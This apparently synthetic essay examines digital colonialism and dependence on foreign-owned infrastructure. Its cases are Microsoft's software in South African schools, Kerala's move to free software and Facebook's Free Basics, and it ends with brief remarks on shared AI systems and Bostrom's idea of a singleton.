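# Digital colonialism and dependence on a single infrastructure owner, from foreign platforms to a shared AI system

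## What digital colonialism means and what it asks about AI

Michael Kwet's essay *Digital colonialism*, written for the Transnational Institute, a research organisation, defines the term as the use of digital technology to dominate another nation or territory politically, economically and socially. Kwet and other critics argue that countries of the Global South (roughly Africa, Latin America and the poorer parts of Asia) depend on software, servers and cables owned by foreign companies, and that this dependence repeats features of colonial rule. Their argument raises the more general question of whether societies can remain different and self-governing if they all run on infrastructure that one outside owner controls.

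The question applies to school software or a satellite link as much as to AI. But unlike an office program, which does one kind of job, a single AI system can work in schools, clinics, courts and ministries at once, so dependence on it could affect much more of how a country runs itself.

### The layers under a digital service

A nurse who opens a patient's record on a tablet sees one app, but the app depends on several layers of technology, often with different owners. The tablet sends a request over a mobile network to a data centre, where the clinic's software runs on the cloud, meaning computing and storage that the clinic rents from the company that owns the machines. The software fetches the patient's data, and an AI model may then summarise it.

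| Layer | What it includes | What control of it allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Devices | Phones, laptops, their chips and operating systems | Choosing what comes preinstalled, which programs will run and when updates end |
| Network | Undersea cables, mobile masts, satellites | Setting the price of a connection, blocking traffic, disconnecting a place |
| Cloud | Data centres and the computing they rent out | Suspending an account, and with it everything that runs there |
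| Software | Programs, licences, file formats | Setting fees and terms, and deciding what other programs can read the files |
| Data | Records, messages, traces of where people go | Learning about users, selling what it reveals, training AI on it |
| AI models | Systems that write, translate, classify or advise | Changing the answers, refusing some uses, retiring the model |

The cloud matters more than its place in the middle of the table suggests because, as Kwet describes, it removed an earlier way to avoid dependence. Free and open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it, so a ministry could install a copy and keep it whatever the author later decided. When the program runs on a company's computers, the ministry has no copy to study or change, and those freedoms are of little use. The ministry also can no longer use the software once its account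 closes, whereas an installed copy usually keeps working even if its maker abandons it.

Whoever controls a lower layer also has power over the layers above it. A cloud company can stop someone else's AI model by refusing to run it. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are especially vulnerable to this because customers usually reach them through the developer's cloud or a partner's. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters so that others can run the models on their own machines. Users then no longer depend on the developer to run the model, but they still depend on the hardware. The historian Quinn Slobodian writes in The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* that China has built its own full range of hardware, software and apps, except for high-end AI chips.

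A country that requires data to be stored locally can still depend on a foreign company that owns the building, the servers and the software. *Security implications of digitalization* (2021) distinguishes data sovereignty, which mainly concerns where data is stored, from digital sovereignty, which also covers the hardware and the network.

According to Kwet, at the start of the 2020s American companies led the markets outside the United States and China for search engines, browsers, phone and laptop operating systems, office software and cloud services. These companies compete, so customers have some choice. But they all answer to the same government, and choosing among them gives customers little protection against an order from it.

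### From broadcasting to data

Critics first made this kind of argument about television and news. Herbert Schiller (1969), in *Mass communications and American empire*, argued that mass media had become part of how the United States held power abroad, and that each advance in electronics extended American influence. *Treinta años de economía política de la comunicación*, a Spanish survey of Schiller's work, lists among his lasting concerns thoughtless technological development that perpetuates dependence, and the doctrine of "free flow", the view that information should cross borders without state interference.

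In the 1970s, postcolonial states proposed a New World Information and Communication Order at UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, to correct an imbalance in the flow of news and strengthen their own communication systems. By one estimate of the time, about ten times as much news moved from the West to developing countries as came back. Slobodian points out that the complaint already covered infrastructure, such as telephone wires, submarine cables and electrical grids, as well as programmes. The United States and the United Kingdom defended the free flow of information, and Western critics warned that the plan would give governments a pretext to restrict the press. Both countries left UNESCO in the mid-1980s, and the proposal faded.

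By then, Thomas McPhail had called this colonialism in *Electronic Colonialism* (1981). In McPhail's account, which closely resembles the current one, a country becomes dependent by importing hardware and foreign software, along with engineers, technicians and technical protocols that carry foreign norms.

The origin of the phrase "digital colonialism" is disputed. Some scholars trace it to a 2013 book by Casati, who used it for the belief that any activity that can go digital must do so. In *Colonialismo digital* (2026), Manuel García Domínguez and Lucía Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo found earlier uses closer to today's. A text from 2000 tied the phrase to transnational companies with power over a global market. In 2002 Melinda Robins used a case study in Senegal to ask whether the internet would change old inequalities or reproduce them.

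Substantial academic interest is much more recent. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo searched ten databases for scholarly work in English or Spanish going back to 2001. After discarding duplicates and passing mentions, they kept 51 texts, all from 2015 or later, with numbers rising especially from the pandemic onward. They searched only for the exact phrase, leaving out related terms such as "data colonialism", so the full literature is larger. Slobodian notes that a 2018 article on data colonialism by Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias has over 2,000 citations on Google Scholar, and Kwet's article on digital colonialism has more than 1,000.

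Scholars in communication, law, computer science, anthropology and sociology arrived at similar ideas at about the same time. In *An intellectual history of digital colonialism*, Toussaint Nothias (2025) attributes this to the critique's historical precedents and to digital rights activists from the Global South, who had spent the previous decade developing and popularising the idea. In an interview for NYU's *Digital Power Dynamics*, Nothias said that these activists "in many ways" inspired the scholars.

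Renata Avila, a Guatemalan human rights lawyer, told the Internet Health Report that digital colonialism was a quasi-imperial power over vast numbers of people without their explicit consent, visible in rules, designs and languages. The reading list under that interview includes a 2016 item with "digital colonialism" in its title, published three years before Kwet's article. The phrase was therefore in public use before most of the academic writing appeared. But a few scholars had used it as early as 2000, so the dates don't establish who took the idea from whom.

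### Owning the technology and taking the data

Two accounts have shaped most of the discussion. In *Digital colonialism*, a journal article with the same main title as the essay, Kwet (2019) uses South Africa as a case study to argue that US multinationals exercise imperial control through software, hardware and network connectivity. That control lets them extract wealth through rent and surveillance.

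In *Making data colonialism liveable*, Couldry and Mejias (2019) use "data colonialism" to mean the appropriation of human life as data from which companies extract economic value. They insist that the term is not a metaphor because, in their view, data colonialism seizes social life as historic colonialism seized land and resources.

Kwet starts from ownership of the technology, while Couldry and Mejias start from the taking of data. *In Consideration of Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2023) notes that some writers treat data colonialism as a part of digital colonialism, which also covers hardware and infrastructure. Loss of data and dependence on foreign infrastructure can occur separately. A government that pays for foreign email under a strict privacy contract may give away very little data and still lose its email overnight, while a country with its own cables and servers may let companies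 harvest its citizens' data anyway.

*Decolonial AI* (2020) adds a concern that fits neither account well. It uses the term "algorithmic coloniality" for what happens when algorithms affect how a society allocates resources and how its people behave politically. This concern is about who makes decisions rather than who owns the servers or holds the data.

Writers also disagree about who counts as colonised. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo sort the literature into three positions. Some writers use colonialism as an analogy, with technology companies as colonisers and their users as the colonised. Others see a new stage of colonialism in which the companies dominate states and institutions. On that reading, even Spain, once an imperial power, can become a "digital colony". A third group reserves the term for the continuing domination of historically colonised countries. García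 Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo side with the third group and would rename the other two positions.

There is a good case for their stricter usage, since a term that covers both Spain and Senegal loses most of its connection to colonial history. But if reliance on one foreign AI would weaken a country's ability to govern itself, it would do so in Spain too, whatever we call it. Colonial history helps explain which countries are likely to become dependent and how bad their terms will be.

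### Plural societies, an AI substrate and a singleton

Plural societies keep different laws, languages, values and ways of life side by side. Infrastructure can erode that variety even if no one shuts anything off. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo cite Nothias's finding that in 2024 Siri, Alexa and Google's assistant supported none of Africa's roughly two thousand languages. The Nation's *What Will Be the Language of Our Digital Future?* describes how even digital rights advocates fall back on English, because it is the language of the platforms they organise on and against.

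An AI substrate is the AI system on which a society's institutions and daily services run. The term describes a possible future more than any country today. Several societies could share one substrate, as many now share a cloud provider.

The third term, "singleton", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody else could threaten or thwart. It could contain an enormous variety of people pursuing their own ends.

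A company that sold AI to every country would not meet this definition through market share alone. Its home government could still tax it, break it up or order it to drop a customer, and a rival could overtake it. Even if withdrawing its service would do immense harm, the company could still be subject to some country's law. The distinction would become less clear if governments could no longer function without the company, because they would then be badly placed to discipline it.

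It also matters whether an AI makes the decisions or people make them with its help. Suppose thirty countries use one company's model to assess claims for disability benefits. If the company's directors decide how the model treats claims, the governments depend on people they can bargain with or take to court. If the model itself sets the policy and no person or institution can overrule it, there is nobody behind it to bargain with. Many arrangements would fall between these two, such as an AI that decides individual cases under rules its owner wrote.

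A machine singleton lies at the far end of that range, and might be hard to notice. Bostrom imagines one that enforces only certain background conditions, such as security, while people get on with their lives. Whether societies could stay plural under such a machine is a separate question from whether they can as customers of a company.

### Six questions to ask of any dependence

The known cases range from school software in South Africa to the withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026. They differ in almost every detail, but asking the same six questions about each one makes them comparable.

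1. Who owns the infrastructure? The infrastructure owner is the company, state or person with final control over a system on which others' services run. Users often deal with somebody else, such as a reseller or their own ministry, and may find out who has final control only when the owner uses it.

2. What does the owner get from its users? Fees are the obvious answer. Kwet adds a less obvious one in the case of schools, where a company that puts its software on children's free devices gains adults, and future programmers, who are used to its products. An owner that profits from a country has a reason to keep serving it, and also a reason to make leaving difficult.

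3. Who can withdraw the service, and on whose order? A cut-off is the withdrawal of a digital service from users who depend on it, whether the owner chooses it or a government orders it. Slobodian observes that states have become ever more able to block digital services and to coerce private providers. A country that signs a contract with a foreign company may therefore be relying on that company's government as well.

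4. With what notice? Avila gives an example that falls short of a cut-off. At the end of 2017 Facebook tried out changes to its news feed in Sri Lanka, Bolivia, Slovakia, Serbia, Guatemala and Cambodia, and visits to the pages of publications and organisations fell instantly. A newspaper that relied on those visits had no time to find readers another way.

5. What could replace the service, and how fast? Replacement time is how long users would need to restore the lost function by other means. It means little without the answer on notice. If users start work on the day they hear, they go without the function for the replacement time minus the notice. Sixty days' warning covers a move that takes thirty. With no warning the same move leaves a month's gap, which a sports club can live with and a hospital may not.

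6. What say do the users have? Nathan Schneider argues in *Governable Stacks against Digital Colonialism* that the design of social platforms favours rule by their owners over self-government by users, and that campaigns of digital resistance often rely on the very firms they oppose. Users can have a say without owning anything, through a contract, a regulator or a vote. Nor does a single system have to exclude them: Bostrom allows that the inhabitants of a singleton, or representatives they elect, could decide what it does.

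## Microsoft in South African schools and free software in Kerala

Kwet developed the theory of digital colonialism largely by studying schools. For a March 2019 doctoral thesis, Kwet interviewed officials, company staff and outside experts about Operation Phakisa Education, a 2015 South African government plan to bring digital technology quickly into every public school. The theory is meant to explain how a company profits from infrastructure it owns abroad and why its customers find it hard to leave. Kerala, an Indian state that removed Microsoft's software from its public schools, is a useful test of the second explanation.

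### How ownership becomes income

The theory starts from control of software, hardware and network connectivity. Kwet compares them to the railways that colonial powers built in Africa, which ran from the interior to ports and military stations and did little to connect the people in between. Software likewise has its owner's purposes built into it. Kwet borrows the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's phrase "code is law", meaning that a program's design permits or prevents behaviour much as a law does. If an e-book program blocks copying, a teacher can't copy a page for the class, even where copyright law would allow it.

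Owners make money from control through rent and surveillance. Rent, as Kwet uses the word, is what an owner charges for the use of something it controls, such as a program or a network. Surveillance means gathering data on what people do. Companies use this data to target advertising, score borrowers or assess pupils.

Data also helps the owner keep its lead. A company with more data can build a better service, which attracts more users, who supply more data. Lin Zhou, head of IBM's Watson Education business, described the first step to Kwet, saying that machine learning never has enough data and that the more a company knows about its users, the better it can predict what they will do. But this loop only works for services that learn from use. Adaptive learning software, which chooses each exercise from the pupil's earlier answers, can improve with every class that uses it, while a word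 processor installed on a school computer doesn't improve when a pupil types an essay. Several of the people Kwet interviewed wanted adaptive learning software for South Africa.

Free software used to offer protection against an owner's decisions. Canonical, the company behind the Linux-based system Ubuntu, once connected the search box on users' desktops to Amazon. Users objected, and the licence let anyone publish a version without the feature, so Canonical had good reason to back down, and did. Nobody outside Google can publish a modified version of a Google service. In Bot Populi's *Flying the KITE High Against Digital Colonialism*, Kwet adds that a company can take a free program, change it and run it on its own servers without publishing the changes. Free-software programmers wrote the Affero General Public License to close this gap, but few projects have adopted it.

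### What Microsoft offered South African schools

In 2002 Microsoft offered its software free to every school in South Africa. President Thabo Mbeki accepted, and Kwet reports that 6,000 schools had received it by 2004. A five-year national agreement followed in 2003. Microsoft trained 17,000 teachers to use its products during those five years, and the government renewed the agreement for three years in 2008. When the national agreement lapsed, provinces began to sign their own. By 2018 Microsoft had agreements with five of the nine provincial education departments, and a sixth was in talks with Google. The other three may have had no province-wide contract. An official in the national education department said that schools in one of them, the Northern Cape, ran open-source operating systems.

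Microsoft did more than license its software. It says it has trained over 31,000 South African teachers and school leaders. It partnered with the University of Venda to give every student a tablet, and with the city of Johannesburg on a plan to offer a million residents free computer training, including in Microsoft Office. Kwet sees these programmes as a way to secure future customers. They also met a real need, since provinces had little money for school technology. One official told Kwet that the government looked to companies to pay for needs such as teacher training.

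Kwet's evidence that Microsoft extracted data from pupils is weaker. The 2021 essay says that Microsoft approached the Department of Basic Education with a proposal to collect data "for the lifecycle of the user". The thesis traces this claim to a 2015 interview with an official in the telecommunications department, who described one Office 365 account that a pupil would keep through university and into work, so that the education department could see what became of its former pupils. The data would pass through Microsoft's cloud. The official also said that the government had not adopted the idea.

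The Michael and Susan Dell Foundation was already supplying provinces with a system that recorded grades, attendance and "social issues", to which schools uploaded data weekly. Alister Payne, whose company sold Google's products to schools, told Kwet that Microsoft was collecting nothing from software on the schools' own machines. Kwet replies that Microsoft was by then building data analysis into Office 365. The South African evidence that Microsoft gained customers is much stronger than the evidence that it harvested children's data.

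The shift to online accounts also let Microsoft cut off access in a day, by its own choice or on an American government order. A fixed-term contract for installed programs gives a province years of notice. Kwet's main concern in the schools, though, is that leaving Microsoft becomes harder each year.

Pupils, parents and teachers had little influence over this. The government designed Operation Phakisa Education in private. When Kwet asked a Microsoft employee which provinces had signed agreements, the employee thought it inappropriate to say.

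### Why leaving gets harder

In 2002 South Africa's National Advisory Council on Innovation warned that Microsoft's closed file formats tied users to its programs, because other software couldn't read the documents. Kwet notes that other programs can now open many of these files but often spoil the formatting. A school that switches may therefore have to repair years of worksheets and exam papers. It must also retrain its teachers and change any course built around Microsoft Office.

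Another advisory body, the Presidential National Commission, argued in 2004 that savings on licences would eventually cover these costs. That depends on what Microsoft charges. If a province spent 60 million rand on retraining and conversion and then saved 20 million rand a year in fees, it would recover the cost in three years. If Microsoft halved its fees, recovery would take six years, and if it gave the software away, the province would never recover the cost from licence savings alone. The cost of retraining also rises with each teacher who learns only Microsoft's programs.

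Kwet cites a 2003 statement by Microsoft's chief sales executive, Orlando Ayala, that the company offered steep discounts to keep out competitors and should "under NO circumstances lose against Linux". Kwet also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Microsoft proposed paying a Nigerian government contractor $400,000 under a joint marketing agreement while trying to persuade it to replace Linux with Windows on thousands of school laptops.

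In South Africa, however, Kwet found no sign that anyone had forced the government to choose Microsoft. The cabinet had adopted a policy preferring free software in 2007, but the education department didn't follow it. Kwet argues that officials knew too little about software licences to see why they mattered, and that choosing Microsoft was safe for their careers because nobody blames Windows when a project built on it fails. An official in Gauteng province worried that free software might bring down a whole department, a fear Kwet considers groundless. In the Western Cape, ten schools were due to try free software but dropped the plan because they thought too few people knew how to support it.

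That belief can be self-fulfilling. If no school uses free software, few technicians learn to maintain it, and the next school has the same reason to refuse it.

### How Kerala left

Kerala, a state in southern India where annual income per head was about $566, started in much the same position. Its government launched a school computing project, IT@School, in 2001 with Microsoft as the main supplier. Intel was also training teachers across India to use Microsoft's programs. According to Bot Populi, Microsoft then discovered that many schools had pirated copies of its software and joined the police in raiding the schools, although members of IT@School had asked it not to.

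The raids gave opponents of Microsoft an issue that teachers cared about. The Free Software Foundation India, an activist group, campaigned with a teachers' union, the Kerala State Teacher's Association. In 2003 the state made Linux and the free office suite OpenOffice optional subjects. In 2005 it announced that it would migrate completely, in phases, and in 2006 it released its own version of Linux for schools. Open Source For You's *NLSIU Hails Kerala's KITE As India's Benchmark Model For Open Source Transformation* (2025) dates the full move to 2007.

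Replacement therefore took about two years from the decision, or four from the first optional lessons. Schools could keep using their old programs while they prepared, which a sudden cut-off would have prevented. Kerala also provided much of what schools in the Western Cape had lacked. Between 2007 and 2012 the project taught computing skills to as many as 150,000 teachers, and by 2011 about half a million students were using its Linux system.

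The project became a state-owned company, Kerala Infrastructure and Technology for Education (KITE), in 2017. Its system bundles more than 50 free applications and has reached over 16,000 public schools. *Kerala Launches KITE GNU Linux 22.04 For Schools*, an item on IAS Express, a site for exam candidates, reports that a new version came out in August 2024 for 300,000 school computers. In July 2025 the National Law School of India University published a study presenting KITE as a national model for using free software.

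### What Kerala saved

The usual figure for the savings, 30 billion rupees (about $350 million at 2025 exchange rates), comes from KITE itself. K. Anvar Sadath, its executive director, told The Hindu that licences for commercial equivalents of the bundled programs would have cost 150,000 rupees per computer. The News Minute's *How switching to Linux-based free OS is saving Kerala govt schools* reports over 200,000 computers. At 150,000 rupees each, licences for 200,000 computers would cost exactly 30 billion rupees.

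The result depends almost entirely on the assumed licence cost. In Firstpost's *Free Software Saves Kerala Schools Rs 11 Crore* (2017), the same official estimated a minimum saving of 110 million rupees on 11,065 machines, or about 10,000 rupees each. At that rate, 200,000 computers would save 2 billion rupees, a fifteenth of the usual figure of 30 billion. The higher estimate includes software for mapping, publishing and 3D animation, much of which a poor school would probably never have bought. Neither estimate subtracts what Kerala spent on building its own system and training people to use it. The figure is still 30 billion in reports that now put the number of machines at 300,000, so people seem to be repeating it without recalculating it.

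Kerala very likely saved money, but the figure of 30 billion rupees is not a measured result. Sadath also told FactorDaily that the saving was not what mattered most. The state gained control over when to change its software, and no foreign company can take back the programs already installed. KITE's system is based on Ubuntu. If Canonical abandoned Ubuntu, the schools' computers would still start, and KITE could continue the work from the published code.

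That protection did not extend to online services. In 2021, during the pandemic, KITE began rolling out Google's suite of classroom tools, with free accounts for 4.7 million students and 170,000 teachers. Bot Populi reports that free-software activists protested and that the move went against the state's own policy. KITE's chief executive said that the state had no other system ready at that scale and that the arrangement ended the same year. Free video-conferencing programs still need paid servers, and Praveen Arimbrathodiyil, one of the activists, conceded that running them for millions of people would be "a massive cost". KITE had also rented Amazon's cloud in 2018 and 2019 before moving to a government data centre.

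Public ownership has not settled every question about pupils' data. KITE's free school-management program has fields for religion and caste. Students may leave them blank, but Indian newspapers have reported that some schools fill them in anyway. Families may care more about who can see those fields than about where the program was made.

### One digital empire or several

Kwet's theory treats the United States as the only empire. In support, Kwet cites figures from the economist Sean Starrs on profits among the world's largest listed firms. US companies earn 76 percent of these profits in software and IT services, and Chinese companies earn 10 percent. In computer hardware and equipment, the shares are 63 and 6 percent. In a 2024 book, *Digital Degrowth*, Kwet puts American ownership of the world's cloud infrastructure at 73 percent and China's at 6 percent, according to Daire Ní Chnáimh's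 review of the same title.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers based in Africa, describes both American and Chinese companies as engaged in "something of a digital land grab". Huawei plans to invest $430 million in African data centres, and Alibaba sells cloud services in South Africa. Microsoft is also expanding, in partnership with the Emirati company G42. On this account, African countries face two outside powers, and China is becoming a dominant influence in digital infrastructure.

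Kwet replies that most Chinese technology companies dominate only inside China. The 2021 essay lists Huawei's 5G equipment, surveillance cameras from Hikvision and Dahua, and TikTok as exceptions. Kwet is right about the totals, but these exceptions are a problem for the theory, because network equipment belongs to one of Kwet's three pillars and cameras are a direct means of surveillance. Global profit shares are also a poor measure of a particular country's dependence. A government whose mobile network and data centre both come from Huawei depends on Huawei, even if Microsoft makes far more money worldwide. Ní Chnáimh, who is sympathetic to the book, sees a similar gap and asks, "US capital profits, but does it control?"

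Ben Guirat and Mühlberg (2025), in *Resistance Technologies*, accept Kwet's account and treat China as the only country in the Global South able to compete with American technology. That may well be true, but other countries could still come to depend on infrastructure China owns. A second supplier improves their bargaining position, at least until they have built their systems around one of the two.

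Local governments also make their own choices. Segun and colleagues report that the Ugandan police credit facial recognition cameras with helping them arrest more than 836 suspects, and that activists fear what the police will do with the system. Huawei supplied the technology, but the police decided how to use it. Kwet's thesis takes local power into account, arguing that South Africa's school technology policy serves the ruling classes of both South Africa and the United States. Still, American domination explains less of the outcome if local politics explains much of it.

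Kerala and South Africa both started with Microsoft in their schools, had little money to spare and adopted policies in favour of free software. Kerala carried out its policy after teachers organised and the state built a system and trained people to run it. South Africa's education department disregarded a similar policy without anyone forcing it to. Kwet's theory accounts well for the discounts, gifts and habits that made Microsoft hard to leave, and for Kerala's turn to Google during the pandemic, but it can't be used to predict which government would leave despite the difficulty.

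### What Kwet proposes

The thesis recommends what Kwet calls "People's Technology for People's Power": free software, internet services that no single company runs, and lessons in how technology distributes power. It also suggests, at least temporarily, keeping companies such as Microsoft and Google from building infrastructure for public services. Kwet takes this idea from the economist Ha-Joon Chang, who argues that today's rich countries protected their young industries from foreign competition while they grew.

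By the time Kwet wrote about Kerala, free software alone had come to seem "a weak weapon", and later proposals go much further. Kwet's *Digital Ecosocialism* (2022) sets out a Digital Tech Deal based on anti-imperialism, reparations, the abolition of class and degrowth (a planned reduction in the total material resources that humanity uses). Kwet develops this in the book *Digital Degrowth* (2024), arguing that the planet cannot supply everyone with a Western level of consumption, so rich countries must consume less and wealth must move to poor ones. On this view, a digital economy that concentrates wealth in American companies hinders both changes.

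Ní Chnáimh describes the plan as having ten points, including an end to intellectual property, public ownership of internet infrastructure, platforms and data, and the abolition of the advertising industry. Kwet calls for a boycott of large American technology companies and expects change to require strikes and civil disobedience on an unprecedented scale. Ní Chnáimh acknowledges that there is no straightforward way to carry out the plan.

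Kerala's schools switched to free software through a union campaign, a state mandate and several years of training, all within a market economy. The narrower remedy therefore has a precedent, though mainly for programs on a school's own computers. Neither remedy yet covers hardware. Anyone may copy a free program at almost no cost, but making a laptop takes minerals, chips and factories in many countries. Kwet writes that "we need to figure out how to socialise the multifaceted supply chain across borders", and Ní Chnáimh doubts that anyone could make such hardware on equal terms for all the countries involved.

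## Facebook's Free Basics

Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta, built a service to connect people who couldn't afford mobile data to the internet through its own servers. Anyone with no other way online would lose access if Facebook ended the service, whereas Kerala's schools can keep running their free programs whatever happens to the people who wrote them. Facebook launched the service in Zambia in July 2014 as the Internet.org app, renamed it Free Basics in 2015, and by July 2019 listed 65 countries where it was available.

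### How the free service worked

Mobile operators usually charge for the amount of data a phone uses, but with zero-rating they don't count traffic to certain sites. Facebook had used zero-rating since 2010 for a text-only version of its own site. *Access granted* (Nothias, 2020) describes how Internet.org extended the idea to other companies' sites. In Zambia, Facebook and the operator Airtel offered 13 services, including Facebook, Google, Wikipedia, a job portal and a women's rights organisation. Users still had to pay for data to visit the rest of the web.

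Facebook eventually had more than 100 partner operators, and many operators' equipment could exempt only a short list of addresses from charges. *Implementing a secure web-based proxy service for Discover*, by Facebook's engineers, describes their solution. Each operator exempted a single address, freebasics.com. Users' page requests went to Facebook's proxy, a server that acts as a go-between. The proxy fetched the page from the site's own server, rewrote its links to go through freebasics.com as well, and sent it to the user's phone.

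Websites paid nothing to join, according to Facebook's *Announcing the Internet.org Platform* (2015), and Facebook says it didn't pay the operators for the mobile data they gave away. The operators hoped to win customers. BuzzFeed News found that Digicel advertised Free Basics in Panama to people on its competitors' networks.

Sites had to follow Facebook's *Participation Guidelines*, which ruled out video, internet calls, file transfer and photos larger than 200 kilobytes. Pages also had to work without JavaScript, the programming language behind most interactive websites. If a site broke the technical rules after joining, Facebook blocked it until the offending content was gone.

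These limits had a practical basis. In *Inside the Walled Garden*, Sen, Ahmad and colleagues put their own news site and educational site on the service and recorded 47,000 unique visitors between September 2016 and January 2017. About half the requests from Pakistan came from very simple browsers on basic phones. But many other visitors had capable smartphones and still got the reduced version.

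The free service was also slow. In tests in Pakistan, paid connections delivered data 4 to 12 times faster on the same SIM card. Facebook's proxy appeared to limit speeds to 150 kilobits per second, so the largest permitted photo would take about 11 seconds to load. On one Pakistani operator, Zong, the typical speed was 20 kilobits per second, and the same photo would take 80 seconds. Distance added to the delay, because a request from Pakistan usually went to Frankfurt and then to a Facebook data centre in Sweden or Oregon, even when the site's server was in Mumbai.

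### What Facebook gained and what it could see

When Mark Zuckerberg launched Internet.org in 2013, he argued that connecting the next few billion people might not be profitable for a very long time. Facebook charged neither users nor websites, so it collected no rent in Kwet's sense. It did gain users, which can be reason enough for an owner to offer a service free. Facebook appeared at the top of the main page in the versions researchers later tested, and the app urged people to log in or sign up. *The visual features of Facebook's "free" access* (Nothias, 2022) cites internal documents showing that the programme brought Facebook about 10 million new users a month in the second half of 2021.

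Facebook also gained a view of what people did on other sites, because all traffic passed through its proxy. Facebook's *Technical Guidelines* state that the Android app kept page contents encrypted all the way between the user and the site, unless the site opted out. On the mobile website, which people with basic phones used, Facebook's servers briefly decrypted the information. The company says it stored only each site's name and the amount of data used, along with cookies (small files that let a site recognise a returning visitor) in a form it couldn't read.

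Even on that account, Facebook could record which sites people visited. Global Voices' *Facebook's Free Basics Doesn't Connect You to the Global Internet* (2017) reports that Facebook could also see when they visited and for how long, whether or not they had logged in to Facebook. A researcher in Colombia noticed that her Facebook feed began to reflect what she had read elsewhere in the app. This is one person's impression, so it is weak evidence that Facebook used the data to tailor feeds, though the collection itself isn't in doubt.

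### The dispute in India

In 2013, 15 percent of India's population was online, which left about a billion people for Facebook to reach. Zuckerberg met Prime Minister Narendra Modi in October 2014, and a few months later Internet.org announced that its app would launch in six Indian states.

A loose group of activists called Save the Internet opposed Free Basics. They argued that it violated net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally and not charge different fees for different kinds. They also said that Facebook did not explain how it chose the sites and that it favoured Western services over Indian start-ups. Fortune (2015) reported that some Indian companies pulled out after agreeing to take part.

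In May 2015 Facebook made a concession to critics by opening the service to any developer who met its technical rules. Critics had also complained that "Internet.org" sounded like a charity offering the whole internet, and in September Facebook renamed the app Free Basics. Facebook's *Update to Internet.org Free Basic Services* (2015) announced more than 60 new services across 19 countries.

On 9 December 2015 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India asked the public whether operators should be allowed to charge different prices for different sites. Facebook responded with a large advertising campaign under the slogan "Save Free Basics" and prompted its Indian users to send the regulator a prewritten email of support. The spending made the project look less like philanthropy, which gave critics another argument against it. The regulator temporarily blocked Free Basics, and on 8 February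 2016 it issued its ruling, the *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016*. In it, the regulator noted that most individual comments hadn't addressed the questions it asked.

The ruling forbids operators from charging different prices for data depending on what the customer is looking at. It also forbids them from achieving the same effect through deals with other companies, which covers Free Basics. The regulator can fine an operator that disobeys 50,000 rupees a day, up to 5 million, which is a small sum for a national operator, but it can also order the operator to withdraw the tariff.

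The regulator accepted that free access to a few sites might bring some people online. It doubted that they would move far beyond those sites, because people who couldn't afford the internet before a free sample still couldn't afford it afterward. Most Indians were not yet online, and the regulator feared that a company's choice of sites would shape the knowledge and outlook of those who did go online. It thought warnings and fuller disclosure wouldn't help much, since people can't judge internet access properly until they have used it.

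The regulator's other reasons concerned competition and speech. Large companies could bargain for a place in a free package more easily than small ones, and an operator might favour its own services. The regulator also wanted internet use to advance the right to receive a range of opinions, which is part of the Indian constitution's guarantee of free speech. It considered judging each tariff separately but decided this would be slow and uncertain, and would favour whoever could afford lawyers.

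Affordability is also an argument against the ban, since people who can't pay for the full internet may be left with nothing if the free part is banned. In response, the regulator still allows operators to give away a limited amount of data, provided that customers can use it on any site.

New offers had to stop immediately, while packages customers had already bought could run for up to six months. The public had more say in this than in any of the South African decisions about school software. Still, most of the campaigners were urban, middle-class technology workers, journalists and lawyers, and people without internet access could not easily join a debate held largely online.

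After the ruling, Marc Andreessen, a member of Facebook's board, tweeted that anti-colonialism had been economically catastrophic for India for decades. Nothias notes that the tweet caused outrage and helped popularize the idea of digital colonialism, with Free Basics as the standard example. Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, cite the tweet as a sign that a neo-colonial legacy still shapes capitalism.

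### One gateway, many countries

Facebook offered a separate version of Free Basics in each country, meant to provide suitable languages and local content. In spring 2017 Global Voices, an international network of writers and digital rights activists, examined how well the app met this aim in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya, Mexico, Pakistan and the Philippines. Researchers in each country used the app and assessed it against the same benchmarks for usability, connection quality, language, content and privacy.

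None of the versions adequately covered the local population's languages, according to Global Voices' *Can Facebook Connect the Next Billion?* (2017). The app offered only one local language in Pakistan and one in the Philippines, though both countries have many. In Ghana, the operator Tigo's version was available only in English.

Each version typically contained 120 to 150 services, but most were under a drop-down menu that a newcomer could easily miss. American companies supplied more of the services on the main pages than companies from any other country. The Philippine page had a wide variety of local content, while the Mexican one had a single local service, the website of a foundation belonging to Carlos Slim, the billionaire behind the operator that provided the app. The researchers found no public service sites outside the Philippines.

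In a statement reprinted in Nieman Lab's *What hath Facebook wrought?* (2017), Facebook replied that the study contained significant inaccuracies and that a small group of contributors couldn't represent millions of users in more than 65 countries. A small team can establish which languages and sites the versions it tested offered, though not how satisfied those users were. Facebook didn't dispute any particular item in its statement.

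Facebook told developers that it didn't reject services from Free Basics for violating its Community Standards, its rules for posts on Facebook. But the technical rules of Free Basics could still determine what people read. In Myanmar, it carried one local news site, 7Day Daily. The site's manager told the researchers Daniel O'Maley and Amba Kak that Facebook had also approached other outlets, but they lacked the skills to maintain a stripped-down site. In Zambia, the scholar Wendy Willems found news sites posting whole articles on Facebook so that readers could avoid data charges. Publishers in both countries had to adapt to rules set by Facebook, and a change to those rules would have affected dozens of countries at once.

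### A quiet expansion in Africa

Free Basics still worked in 28 African countries in July 2019, although many observers had thought the Indian ban was the end of it. Nothias found this by trying the Free Basics address from almost every country in Africa through a virtual private network, which makes a computer appear to be in another country. The service had been available in 32 African countries at some point since 2014. Facebook's own list was out of date. It omitted Botswana, where the service was live, and included Congo, Morocco and Chad, where it was not.

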